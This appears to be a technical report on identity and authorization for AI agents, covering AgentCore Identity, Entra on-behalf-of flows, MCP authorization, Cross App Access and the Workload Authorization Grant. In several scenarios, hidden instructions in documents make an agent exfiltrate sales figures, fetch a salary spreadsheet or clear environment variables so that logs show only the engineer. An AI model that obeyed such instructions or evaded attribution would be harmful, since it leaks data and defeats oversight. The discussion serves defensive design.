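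The preview supports AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway and Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), where customers run programs in containers. According to 林, a JWT lasts at most one hour. An X.509 certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to as little as 1 hour. A service that verifies the credential can set a stricter limit, down to 15 minutes. By default, a stolen private key would be useful for at most half as long as one from Google Cloud. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since an attacker can copy a sales table in minutes.

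A company can manage the identities centrally across all its AWS accounts. Each identity's name includes the company's organisation ID so that security staff can trace it. AWS offers the preview free in all its commercial regions.

It is less clear how the new identities relate to IAM roles. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), published the day after the launch, found no answer in the announcements. 林 presents the preview as a remedy for programs that share one role, and describes how AWS issues the credentials but not which permissions come with them. The new identities might hold permissions directly, as Google Cloud's do, or they might be a new way to obtain a role, since AWS has long let programs exchange outside JWTs and certificates for a role's temporary credentials.

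If an agent's attested identity gives it a role that can read every table in the company, the main security improvement is that the logs record which agent read them. KBY Technologies argues that an agent under a broad role has that role's full reach "whatever label its identity carries". It recommends that administrators list the role used by every program that calls a model through Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. That work is worth doing under either design, because administrators have to know what each agent needs before they can narrow its permissions.

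### What attestation proves about an agent

The reporting agent's directory entry in Entra lists its sponsor and blueprint, but it cannot show that the program requesting a token is that agent. An attested credential can show that the request comes from a particular deployment, although a Google Cloud SPIFFE ID does not include the owner's name or describe the agent's purpose.

Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* shows how an agent on AWS can use an Entra agent identity without a stored secret. A signed token from AWS serves as the blueprint's federated credential. Entra also accepts SPIFFE credentials and the tokens that EKS gives to its containers for this purpose. An EKS token identifies a program by its cluster and its service account in that cluster, so Entra treats containers that share a service account as the same program.

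Even a precise attestation covers little of what controls an agent's behaviour. A Google Cloud identity is tied to the resource that hosts the agent, so it stays the same if a developer switches the model or rewrites the agent's instructions within that resource. Some SPIFFE systems can also require a fingerprint of the program's container image, which changes whenever the code does. That fingerprint doesn't cover anything the agent loads while it runs, such as the employee's request and the file from the drive. It also doesn't cover the model if another company hosts it.

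The checks described above don't detect prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in that file makes the reporting agent send the sales figures elsewhere, the request still passes them all, because it comes from the right program with a properly bound token.

The proof is also harder to get for agents that run on employees' laptops, where no cloud platform starts the program. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) looks at how a company can distinguish an engineer's actions on AWS from those of a coding agent on the same laptop. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex put a session number in an environment variable, a setting that the programs they start can read. An identity provider can add the agent's name and session to the token it issues, and a recent AWS feature copies these details into AWS's logs.

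Steele considers the variables a reasonable basis because agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. The variables are probably good enough for tracing an accidental deletion, but they are weak protection against an attack. A hidden instruction could make the agent clear the variable before it runs a command, and the log might then show only the engineer.

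## Acting with a user's authority

The reporting agent can now prove which program it is, but it must also have the employee's authority, because the file it needs belongs to the employee and the sales table has rows that some employees aren't allowed to see. The employee approves access to the drive on a consent screen. For the sales table, the agent exchanges the token from the employee's login for a new one that the database accepts, which doesn't require the employee to approve anything.

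### Delegation and impersonation

RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, allows both impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the employee, while a delegation token also identifies the agent.

An impersonation token identifies only the employee, so the database cannot log the agent's actions separately or apply different rules to the agent, such as forbidding it to delete rows that the employee may delete. Impersonation can still be less dangerous than sharing a password, because the token can be limited to reading one table for a few minutes. A delegation token also identifies the agent, but it can still permit far too much.

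Vendors use terms such as "impersonation" loosely. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* describes an "impersonation flow" in which agents use credentials provided to them, while AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* says that agents authenticate as themselves rather than impersonating users. An administrator has to inspect the token to determine which identity a service will receive.

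### Consent for the drive file

The authorization code grant is the OAuth login with a consent screen described earlier. An agent running on a server has no browser in which the employee could log in, and its code is a poor place to keep the resulting token. A platform can therefore run the login and keep the token in a token vault, a managed store that holds keys and tokens and releases them only to a verified agent. With AgentCore Identity, the process works like this:

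1. The employee asks for the report, and the company's application sends the request to the agent with the employee's login token.
2. AgentCore checks the login token and issues a workload access token that represents both the agent and the employee. It works only with AgentCore's own services.
3. The agent presents the workload access token and asks for access to the drive. The vault has no token for this employee yet, so AgentCore returns a link.
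4. The employee opens the link, signs in to the drive and approves read access.
5. The company's application confirms that the employee who approved is the one who made the request.
6. AgentCore obtains a drive token and stores it in the vault.
7. The agent asks again, receives the drive token and fetches the file.

Google's Agent Identity auth manager does the same job for agents on Google Cloud. It opens the sign-in dialog and stores the resulting token. According to Google Cloud, it also shows what access users have granted and lets the company revoke it.

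### Session binding

Step 5 is necessary because anyone who receives the link can open it. Suppose the employee pastes it into a team chat by mistake, and a manager who is signed in to the drive approves the request. Without step 5, AgentCore would store access to the manager's drive under the employee's name, and the employee's next report could include the manager's files. An attacker could also start a request and send the link to a victim.

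Session binding ensures that the person who consents is the person who made the request. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, AgentCore sends the browser to a page in the company's application after the approval. That page checks whether the user logged in to the application in that browser is the one who made the request. If so, it confirms this to AgentCore, which then fetches the drive token. Classmethod's *Implementing User Delegated Authorization (3LO) with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* explains that AgentCore doesn't save a token without this confirmation.

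The company has to write this check itself, and it is easy to get wrong. AWS says the page must take the user's identity from the browser's active session, not from a remote cache. A cache might return the identity of the employee who started the request even though the manager approved it, and the check would then pass every time. AWS's starter toolkit also completes the confirmation automatically during local testing, so a prototype can work without the check that the deployed version needs. Each link expires after 10 minutes, which gives an attacker less time to get someone to click on it.

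Session binding compares logins at the company's application, not at the drive. An employee whose browser is signed in to a personal drive account can therefore approve access to that account and still pass the check.

### What the vault protects

AWS encrypts the vault's contents with a key that either AWS or the customer manages. AWS says the vault releases a credential only to the agent that obtained it, and only when that agent is working for the same user, so the reporting agent can't fetch this employee's drive token while working for a colleague.

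Administrators can also limit which credentials each agent can obtain. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* describes how to do this with an IAM policy attached to the agent's role. The reporting agent's policy would list its workload identity and the drive credential, while the mailing agent's policy would omit that credential. The two agents need separate roles for this to work.

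AWS's getting-started tutorial has a looser policy that companies should not copy into production. The policy names a single credential but uses a wildcard for the agent's name, so it covers every workload identity in the directory. It also lets the agent's role read the client secret, the password the company's application uses to identify itself to the drive. A vault is meant partly to keep that secret from the agent.

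Even with a strict policy, AgentCore gives the drive token to the agent's code. The code doesn't need to pass it to the model, but an attacker who takes over the code can copy it. When an agent uses both Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's auth manager encrypts the employee's token, and only the gateway decrypts it, on the way to the drive. A compromised agent could still send requests through the gateway, but it could not use the token elsewhere.

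### Exchanging a token for the sales table

The employee has already logged in with the company's identity provider, which the database also trusts, so another consent screen would add little. Forwarding the employee's login token to the database would be simplest, but the agent would then be impersonating the employee. If other services accept the same token, anyone who stole it from the database could use it to access them too.

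Under RFC 8693, the agent sends the authorization server the employee's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the service and permissions it needs. According to Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, the server must validate both tokens, confirm that this agent may act for this employee, and then apply its rules for the requested service and permissions. The employee's token can name an approved actor in advance in its `may_act` field.

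The server then issues an on-behalf-of token. Decoded, the one for the sales table might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.sales-company.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://sales-company/reports/reporting-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://sales-db.sales-company.example",
  "scope": "sales.read",
  "exp": 1796375700
}
```

Each field is called a claim. The `iss` claim names the issuer, whose public key the database uses to check the token's signature. The others control what the agent can do:

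| Claim | Meaning | What the database does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The subject, the employee whose authority the agent is using | Looks up which rows this employee may read |
| `act` | The actor, the agent making the request | Applies any rules for the agent and records it in the log |
| `aud` | The audience, the service the token is for | Rejects a token made out for another service |
| `scope` | The permitted actions | Refuses everything except reading sales data |
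| `exp` | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Rejects the token after 09:15 UTC on December 4, 2026 |

The agent should request a separate token for each service because, as Arcjet points out, a token with several audiences and several scopes grants every combination of them. For example, if the agent needs to read the sales table and delete old drafts from a mailbox, a single token covering both services and both permissions would also let it delete from the sales table and read the mailbox.

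Amazon Cognito, AWS's service for user logins, added this kind of exchange in November 2026. *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026) reports that the new token has a single audience, a narrower scope and no refresh token. Cognito adds the `act` claim only if the agent sends an actor token, which RFC 8693 makes optional. Without an actor token, the new token names only the employee, so the agent is impersonating the employee rather than acting as a delegate. Cognito's cheapest plan doesn't include the feature.

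AgentCore Identity's on-behalf-of token exchange became generally available in 14 AWS regions on April 30, 2026. AWS says in its launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), that the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent. But in a walk-through with Salesforce, a system for customer records, AWS sets the actor token to "None". Salesforce then returns a token for the user, and nothing in the exchange names the agent as a separate actor. A company that wants agents to appear in another service's logs should therefore check the tokens it receives.

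Even when a token identifies the agent, services may look for that information in different places. McGuinness (2026), in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards define the `act` claim but not a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. The draft separates the application registered with the authorization server (`client_id`), the person who authorized the request (`sub`) and the actor (`act.sub`). Many systems record only the first two, which is enough to identify the agent if it has its own registration, but not if several agents share one.

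### Entra's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's version uses the intermediate token T1 from the flows described earlier. If the sales database accepts Entra tokens, the exchange works like this:

1. The employee signs in to the company's application, and Entra issues a token whose audience is the agent's blueprint.
2. The application passes this token to the agent's host.
3. The host presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and receives T1 for the reporting agent.
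4. Acting as the agent identity, the host sends T1 and the employee's token to Entra and names the database and the permission it wants.
5. Entra checks that both tokens belong to the same blueprint and that someone has approved the permission, then issues an access token for the database.

The resulting token names the employee as the user and the reporting agent as the client. Entra puts the agent in its own client field instead of an `act` claim, so a database written to look only for `act` would miss the agent. Entra also uses an older request format than RFC 8693, based on RFC 7523. AgentCore Identity supports both formats, according to AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*.

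The employee's token must name the blueprint as its audience, so a host that has stolen the employee's token for another application can't exchange it here.

### Carrying the user into AWS permissions

Most AWS services check IAM roles and do not accept OAuth tokens, so AWS needs a way to bring the employee's identity into a role. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows one for a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database. AWS's example separates the sales department from finance, and the same method could separate Europe from Asia:

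1. The employee logs in, and the identity provider signs a token that includes the tag "Europe".
2. The agent sends that token to the AWS Security Token Service and asks for a role that can read the sales table.
3. The service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and returns credentials that carry the tag and last 15 minutes.
4. The agent queries the table, and IAM allows the query only if it asks for European rows.

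The agent's own role has no access to the table. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request Asian sales, IAM denies the request, whatever the agent's code does. The protection is weaker if an attacker takes over the code, because the code holds the employee's signed token. The attacker could use that token, and the token of any other employee whose request reaches the same code, until the tokens expire.

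AWS's sample code also gives every session the same name, "agent-user-session", so the session name in the log can't identify the employee. Trusted identity propagation addresses this by attaching the employee's identity to the role session in a form that AWS services can read. The company's application signs the employee in with an identity provider that AWS has been configured to trust and obtains a signed statement of who the employee is, called the identity context. The application includes this statement when it requests the role. If the sales table is in Amazon Redshift, a data warehouse, Redshift can then use the employee's permissions to determine what data to return, as AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes.

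According to AWS (2024), services outside a trusted identity propagation setup still authorize requests by IAM role alone, even though CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, may record the employee's ID. Such a service could let the agent read Asian figures for an employee entitled only to European ones, although the log could show afterward that this had happened.

AWS extended the feature in late 2026 so that the log can record the agent and the laptop's serial number alongside the user. Steele notes that companies can use this information in IAM policies, for example to let an engineer open a file by hand but refuse the same request from the engineer's agent. An agent that clears its environment variables could get past such a rule.

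### When both sets of rights apply

An agent acting for someone should have only the rights that both of them have. If an employee may read and edit European rows, and the agent may read rows from every region, the agent should be able to read European rows when it works for that employee. It should not be able to edit them or read rows from any other region.

KBY Technologies quotes AWS's aim of giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That is only half of the rule, because an agent with all of the employee's access could still edit the rows. The products enforce each half in different places:

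| Route | What applies the employee's limits | What applies the agent's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entra on-behalf-of flow to Microsoft Graph | Graph | Delegated permissions approved for the agent |
| AWS role with the employee's tag | IAM | The role's permissions |
| Trusted identity propagation, supported service | The service | The role's permissions |
| Trusted identity propagation, other AWS services | Nothing | The role's permissions |
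| Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | The agent's own code | The role's permissions |
| Outside drive, through AgentCore or Google's auth manager | The drive | The token's scope |
| Google Cloud service, through the agent's own identity | Nothing | The agent's permissions |

Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's service for searching company documents, is a weak point in AWS's design. The agent's code filters each search to return only the right department's documents. IAM can't check the filter, so a bug or an attacker can remove it. AWS recommends giving each department its own knowledge base when stricter isolation matters.

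The last row may surprise companies that choose Google Cloud for its attested identities. Google Cloud lists user consent as the method for external tools and services, and the agent's own identity for Google Cloud services. If the sales table is in a Google Cloud database and the agent uses its own identity, the database can't apply the employee's limits, just as with a shared service account. The company has to restrict the rows another way or deploy a separate agent for each region.

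How narrowly Entra can limit an agent acting for a user depends on how finely the receiving service divides its permissions. Graph, for instance, can limit an agent to reading mail, but Azure SQL Database has only one delegated permission, `user_impersonation`, which covers whatever the user may do there. An agent that uses it to read a sales table can also edit the table if the user can.

A feature that AWS released in June 2026 has a similar weakness. It lets a company's application find the AWS accounts and roles assigned to a signed-in user and obtain temporary credentials for them (AWS, 2026). This helps agents that manage cloud resources, but a role designed for a human administrator probably permits much more than the agent's task requires. The company could assign the user a second, narrower role for the agent to use.

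AgentCore Identity controls which credentials an agent can draw, but Descope, which sells a competing product, criticises it for a different gap. Descope says that when AgentCore issues a token, it doesn't check whether a particular user, working through a particular agent, should get the requested scope. AgentCore can block a user before the agent starts, for example if they belong to the wrong department. A company that wants trainees to use the reporting agent without access to the drive would need a more specific rule, either in the identity provider or at the drive.

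### Broad scopes and consent that lasts

The employee asked for one file, but the consent screen can offer only the scopes that the drive's provider has defined. AWS's sample code for Google Drive requests `drive.metadata.readonly`, which lets an agent see file names and other details but not the files' contents. Google's general read-only scope lets the agent read every file in the drive. A narrower scope covers only files that the user picks for the application or that the application created. This scope fits the example well, but the developer has to build a file picker into the application.

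The employee's permission remains in effect after the report is finished. AWS presents this as a convenience, since an agent can keep using a person's drive for later tasks while the stored tokens remain valid. Suppose the employee approves read access to the whole drive in January. In June, the agent reads a sales document containing a hidden instruction to fetch a salary spreadsheet, and follows it. The vault releases the token without showing the employee a new consent screen, because the agent and the employee are the same as before. The drive accepts the token because its scope covers the spreadsheet.

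Developers can use the `force_authentication` setting, shown in AWS's tutorial, to make the employee authorize the agent again instead of relying on a stored token. The setting is better kept for sensitive tasks, because employees stop reading prompts that appear too often.

On-behalf-of exchange is designed to avoid repeated prompts, so the employee gets no chance to notice an unusual request. In AWS's example of a human resources application, an administrator configures the connection once, and any employee who can log in to the agent can then reach the application through it. The administrator's choice of scopes therefore matters more than it would with a consent screen.

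### Work that continues without the user

AWS recommends token exchange for real-time work that a logged-in user starts, but also says it suits background calls made when the user has no browser open. The two recommendations are consistent only if the background work finishes while the user's token is still valid. A Cognito login token lasts 60 minutes by default in AWS's tutorial, and Cognito issues no refresh token with the tokens it gives in exchange. So an agent that prepares a report every Monday at 6 a.m. can't use the user's login from Friday afternoon.

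The agent can use stored consent for the drive if the drive issued a refresh token, which the vault can use to renew the access token. For the sales table, Entra's on-behalf-of flow can also provide a refresh token if the application asks for one, but the company then has to protect a credential that lasts much longer than the task. Otherwise the agent has to query the table under its own authority. The database then won't apply the employee's limits, so the company should give the scheduled agent access only to rows that everyone who receives the report may see.

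The same choices matter when an employee leaves the company. A database that checks only the signature and expiry of the sample token will accept it until 09:15, even if an administrator disables the employee's account at 09:05. A refresh token for the drive could keep working for months. Another company issued that token, so disabling the employee's login at their own company may not cancel it.

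### User IDs supplied by the application

All of these protections depend on the platform identifying the user correctly. AgentCore normally identifies the user from a signed login token, but it also lets the calling application put a user ID in a request header, which AgentCore doesn't check against a login. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* says this option is for companies that keep their own user IDs and for developers who don't yet have an identity provider to test with.

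If the company's application takes the user ID from a field in the web page, an employee can change it to the finance director's ID and ask the agent for a file. AgentCore then issues a workload access token for the agent and the director, and the vault releases the director's drive token because it belongs to that combination of agent and user. Session binding doesn't help because the director genuinely consented earlier and no one needs to consent again.

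AWS requires a separate IAM permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser`, to send the user ID header. It advises companies to give this permission only to trusted programs, take the user ID from an authenticated login and log which program supplied it. It also advises them to use a policy that denies the permission for agents that don't need the header. For production systems with an identity provider, AWS recommends signed tokens instead.

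Alibaba Cloud has a similar design. Its *Obtain a workload access token* gives the signed token the highest security rating and the caller-supplied ID a medium one, below a token that represents only the agent. Ranking the caller-supplied ID below the agent-only token makes sense, because a program that can name any user may be able to reach every drive in the vault, while a stolen agent-only token exposes what the agent can reach.

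## How another company's service comes to trust an agent

The company that runs the employee's drive has no reason to accept a certificate from the sales company's Google Cloud account or a token from its Entra tenant just because the signature is valid. A valid signature proves only who signed it. Before accepting either, the drive company must decide to trust the issuer and determine which customer's files the issuer's credentials can be used to access.

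An administrator can arrange this by manually registering the agent at the drive and storing the client ID and secret that the drive returns. Forty reporting agents and ten outside services would require 400 registrations, each with a secret to protect and replace. Carleton (2026) explains in *Workload Authorization Grant* that companies don't do this in practice because the employees who create agents for a chat channel, a code repository or a pipeline usually aren't allowed to issue credentials at the services those agents will use. So the company's agents end up sharing one credential.

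### Connecting to an unfamiliar MCP server

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through MCP. Suppose the drive company runs one, and the reporting agent has never used it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the agent's client, the software that makes its MCP requests, can get a token without any earlier arrangement between the two companies. In the current version, from July 2026, the process works like this:

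1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document, usually along with the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization server that issues tokens for the drive.
3. The client fetches that authorization server's own metadata, which lists its login and token addresses and the features it supports.
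4. The client settles on an ID that the authorization server will accept.
5. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request names the MCP server in a `resource` field and includes a hash of a random secret.
6. The employee logs in and approves, and the browser returns to the client with a code.
7. The client checks that the code came from the authorization server it chose, then sends the code there with the random secret and the `resource` field.
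8. The authorization server returns an access token, which the client includes in every request to the MCP server.

A stolen code is useless without the random secret, which only the client that started the login has. The check in step 7 protects clients that deal with many authorization servers, since a malicious server could otherwise trick a client into handing over a code issued by another server. MCP recommends that authorization servers identify themselves in the response but doesn't yet require it. If a server doesn't identify itself and hasn't advertised that it will, the client continues without the check.

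An MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient, and it must not forward the client's token to another service. When the drive's MCP server needs data from a system behind it, it must get a separate token, for example through token exchange.

The rules on scope are looser. If a later request needs a permission the token lacks, the server names the missing scope, and the client should request a new token covering that scope and any it requested before. An agent that reads one file and later edits another therefore keeps both permissions. If the server's first refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope in the metadata document, so the drive company has to keep that list short.

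Authorization is also optional in MCP. Under the specification, an MCP server that runs as a program on the agent's own machine should instead take credentials from the environment. This reintroduces the stored keys that an agent can print by accident.

### How the client identifies itself

OAuth developers usually register an application with each service in advance, but an agent may need a service that its developer has never heard of. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a client use an existing registration if it has one, and otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document. The developer publishes this small file on the web, listing the application's name and the addresses to which a login may return. The file's web address serves as the client ID. The authorization server downloads the file, checks that the ID inside matches the file's address, and rejects any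 login that would return to an address the file doesn't list.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) previously relied on dynamic registration, in which a client signs itself up at each authorization server and receives a new ID from each one. MCP's maintainers have deprecated that method. Under the MCP proposal for the change, trust is based on the client's domain instead of a registration. An authorization server can see which domain published the application and can refuse domains it doesn't know. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which describes the document format, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It was revised on November 2.

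However, the domain doesn't prove who is using the ID. The sample file in the MCP specification requires no client authentication and lets logins return to an address on the user's computer. Another program on that computer could present the same ID, and the user would see the familiar application name on the consent screen. A developer can publish a public key in the file and sign token requests with the matching private key. This works for an agent on a server, but a downloadable application can't keep a key secret if every copy shares it. Even a signed request identifies only the application, so 40 reporting agents built on it would all have the same ID.

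### The employer's identity provider vouches for the employee

With the MCP login, the employee approves each service separately, and the employer takes no part in the decision. With the identity assertion grant, the employer's identity provider approves the connection and confirms the user's identity to the service. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2025) are developing the grant in the IETF's OAuth working group. Okta, which sells an identity provider, calls the arrangement Cross App Access. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes how MCP adopted the grant to move authorization from the individual to the organisation.

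Suppose the reporting agent runs in Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, and the company uses Okta:

1. An administrator at the company allows Claude to connect to the drive and chooses which employees may use the connection. The drive's authorization server must also be set to trust the company's Okta account.
2. The employee signs in to Claude through Okta.
3. Claude sends Okta proof of that login and asks for a grant for the drive.
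4. Okta applies the administrator's rules and returns a short-lived signed JWT that names the employee, the client and the drive's authorization server.
5. Claude presents the JWT to the drive's authorization server.
6. The server checks Okta's signature, confirms that the grant is meant for it and for this client, and finds the employee's account.
7. The server returns an access token, and Claude fetches the file.

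The employee sees no consent screen for the drive. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes the exchange with the service as a single background request. Cameron Leavenworth, an IT engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, recalls that new employees used to work through a queue of approvals. Now the company's 2,000 employees find their tools already connected when they first log in.

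Cross App Access also prevents an employee from connecting a personal drive by mistake, which can happen with session binding. It does this by having Okta name the employee's work account.

The drawback is that employees can't refuse the scopes an administrator chooses for everyone the rule covers, so a hidden instruction in a document can make the agent use a service that the employee never chose to connect. An attacker who takes over the identity provider could also obtain grants for any employee at every connected service. That may add less risk than it seems, because many of these services already use the same identity provider for login.

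Each service decides which issuers' grants to accept. Datadog's *Cross-App Access* explains that Datadog, a monitoring service, accepts grants from Okta and from Claude, and issues an access token that belongs to the user who started the call. When Claude issues the grant, the company that runs the agent also vouches for the user, so Datadog doesn't get a separate statement from the employer's identity provider. Claude is the only agent Datadog supports for cross-app access.

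Okta (2026) announced the beta in Claude on June 18, with connections to Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Five days later, Okta (2026) reported more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access. The feature in Claude has since become generally available, and WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined then. The MCP extension is stable, but the underlying grant is still an IETF draft.

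### An agent with a grant of its own

Cross App Access requires a named user, so it is a poor fit for an agent that serves a whole team. The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) lets such an agent request access on its own behalf. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, published the first version in August 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* that engineers from Anthropic, Defakto, Okta, OpenAI and Ping Identity have submitted WAG to the IETF as a draft.

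An administrator sets up the trust once. At the service's authorization server, they enter the web address of the issuer that signs for the company's agents, along with rules that turn an agent's properties into permissions. The server downloads the issuer's public keys from that address, so the two companies never exchange a secret. In Carleton's version, an agent then gets access as follows:

1. An employee creates the agent on an agent platform, the service that hosts it. Nobody has to inform the drive company.
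2. When the agent needs the drive, the platform signs a short-lived grant describing the agent.
3. The agent presents the grant to the drive's authorization server and names the API it wants to use.
4. The server finds the issuer on its list and checks the signature, the recipient and the expiry time. If these are in order, it has to accept the agent's ID even if it has never seen it before.
5. The drive's rules determine what an agent with these properties may do, and the server returns an ordinary access token.

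The grant for the reporting agent might look like this when decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://sales-company.agents.example",
  "sub": "wimse://sales-company.agents.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": ["https://login.drive.example",
          "https://login.drive.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796375400,
  "exp": 1796375700,
  "jti": "5d10-93c8-4f0e",
  "name": "Reporting Agent",
  "groups": ["sales"],
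  "roles": ["report-reader"]
}
```

The token lasts five minutes, as in Carleton's example. Its `sub` claim holds the agent's permanent ID, which the platform must never reassign. The agent's name can change, so services must not base permissions on it. Groups and roles give no access by themselves. For example, the drive's rules might let agents in the `sales` group read a shared sales folder and nothing else.

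Carleton doesn't cover agents acting for a user, so the grant doesn't identify the employee and the drive can't use it to apply the employee's access limits. If the agent can read the shared folder, anyone who can give the agent instructions can read it too, unless the agent or its platform stops them.

WAG removes the 400 registrations by moving part of the decision to the agent platform. Anyone who can create an agent there and put it in the `sales` group can give it access to the folder without approval from anyone at the drive. Someone who steals the issuer's signing key could invent agents with any properties. Anyone with a copy of a grant can also use it until it expires. Carleton lists proof of possession, the protection that Google Cloud applies to its agents' tokens, among the unfinished parts of the first version.

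To retire an agent, the platform stops signing grants for it but doesn't notify the drive. If grants last five minutes and the drive's access tokens last an hour, an agent that received a grant just before its retirement could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. The agent can't extend this period, because WAG forbids the server to issue refresh tokens.

Every service still has to trust every agent platform separately, so five platforms and 20 services need 100 trust relationships. An identity provider could reduce this to 25 by accepting agents from the five platforms and issuing its own grants to the 20 services. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) names Defakto as an identity provider that already supports this role and says Okta is building support.

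### WAG in Claude

Pogorelec reports that WAG is in public beta in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, and in private beta in Claude Managed Agents, which hosts agents that customers build. PostHog, a product analytics service, and Datadog accept WAG in their MCP servers. CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, uses WAG to connect agents to internal MCP servers, and its teams can build an agent without waiting for an administrator to configure access.

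In Claude Tag, each agent belongs to one Slack channel. When the agent needs an outside system, a proxy gets a 10-minute token signed by Anthropic, exchanges it at that system's authorization server, and attaches the resulting access token to the request. Neither the model nor its sandbox receives either token. This is safer than giving the drive token to the agent's code, as AgentCore does, but an attacker can still misuse the connection by instructing the agent.

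Carleton's first version requires a separate issuer for each customer, so trusting an issuer means trusting one company's agents. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* instead describes one issuer shared by all Claude Tag customers. A valid signature therefore shows only that the token belongs to some customer's agent, and the receiving system has to check the organisation ID in the `sub` claim. Token-checking libraries don't do this automatically. The check is especially important on AWS, where all customers' tokens also have the same audience. An administrator who leaves it out could let another company's Claude agent use their company's AWS role.

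The strictest rule lists the exact agents that a system will accept. Administrators have to update the list when someone deletes and recreates a channel, because the new channel's agent gets a new ID. A simpler rule accepts every agent in the organisation, including agents for channels created later. Claude Tag's tokens contain no groups or roles, so a service can't apply the kind of property rules that Carleton proposes, except rules about the Slack workspace or channel.

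The tokens also contain nothing about the person making the request, so a trainee in the sales channel could get a document through the agent that they can't open themselves. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes teams that connect broad, low-risk tools to shared channels and keep personal tools in direct messages, where the agent acts as the user. This division is sensible if someone decides which tools are low-risk for everyone in the channel.

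Services that adopt WAG now may have to change their systems later. The draft builds on a framework that an IETF working group has taken up, but that group hasn't adopted WAG itself. The guide to competing proposals in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) includes two independent ones, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other, by Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

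### Federation between Google Cloud and Azure

In federation between clouds, one cloud's identity system accepts credentials that another issued. Microsoft's *Next* (2026) describes a research demonstration in which an agent on a Google Cloud virtual machine reads budget data from a service in Azure without storing a secret. The agent has to prove its identity in two ways, the first of which is an Entra token. Google Cloud gives the machine a signed token that identifies its service account, and the agent gets the Entra token by using this signed token as the blueprint's federated credential in Entra's autonomous flow.

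The second proof is a SPIFFE certificate, which the agent's proxy uses to open a mutual TLS connection. The Google and Azure sides have separate trust domains, each with a server that issues certificates. Every five minutes, the two servers exchange the public keys needed to check each other's certificates. A proxy in front of the budget service then checks that the SPIFFE ID is on a list, that the rules allow the agent to perform this operation, that the token is valid and contains the right role, and that the agent is enabled with an acceptable risk rating.

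In tests in April 2026, the agent could read the budget but could not submit one. It lost access when the researchers removed it from the list of SPIFFE IDs or raised its risk rating. A thief with only the token would fail the connection check, but an attacker who controlled the virtual machine could probably use both the token and the proof required for the connection.

The demonstration covers one agent on one type of machine, calling from Google Cloud to Azure. It also required a private network link between the clouds, because Azure's public entry point ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the proxy, so the proxy could not check the agent's certificate.

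Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* (2026) lists further difficulties. Google uses one issuer for all its customers, so Entra has to match the service account's numeric ID; matching its email address fails. Any process on the virtual machine can request the Google token. An Entra blueprint holds at most 20 federated credentials, too few to give each of 40 reporting agents its own Google service account. Microsoft suggests using one service account per cloud and separating the agents within Entra.

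This suggestion gives up less security than it appears to, because any credential on a blueprint already works for all of that blueprint's agents.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Who approves access | Is a user present? | What the company's side stores | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP login | The employee | Yes, to log in and approve | The employee's tokens, and sometimes a client secret or private key | The employee or the service |
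| Cross App Access | The identity provider's administrator | Signs in but doesn't approve each service | Login and access tokens, but no separate secret for each service | The identity provider's administrator or the service |
| WAG | The administrator who sets the service's rules | Not required | No long-lived secret for the service | The agent platform or the service |
| Microsoft's cross-cloud demonstration | Administrators in Entra and at the budget service | Not required | No long-lived client secret | Administrators in Entra or at the budget service |

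Even where the table lists no long-lived secret, the issuer has a signing key, and a thief with that key could impersonate many agents instead of one. Cutting off access at the issuer stops new tokens but not those already issued, so a service that needs to block an agent immediately has to check its own list on every request, as the budget service does.

Cross App Access is best for the employee's private file if the drive supports it, because the drive can apply the employee's own permissions. WAG is better for a scheduled report that uses only a shared folder, because it doesn't depend on anyone's login. Anthropic's announcement lists only Datadog and PostHog as outside services that accept WAG in their MCP servers, so companies will probably need stored consent or API keys for most other services for some time.

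## Proving identity and authority to websites and merchants

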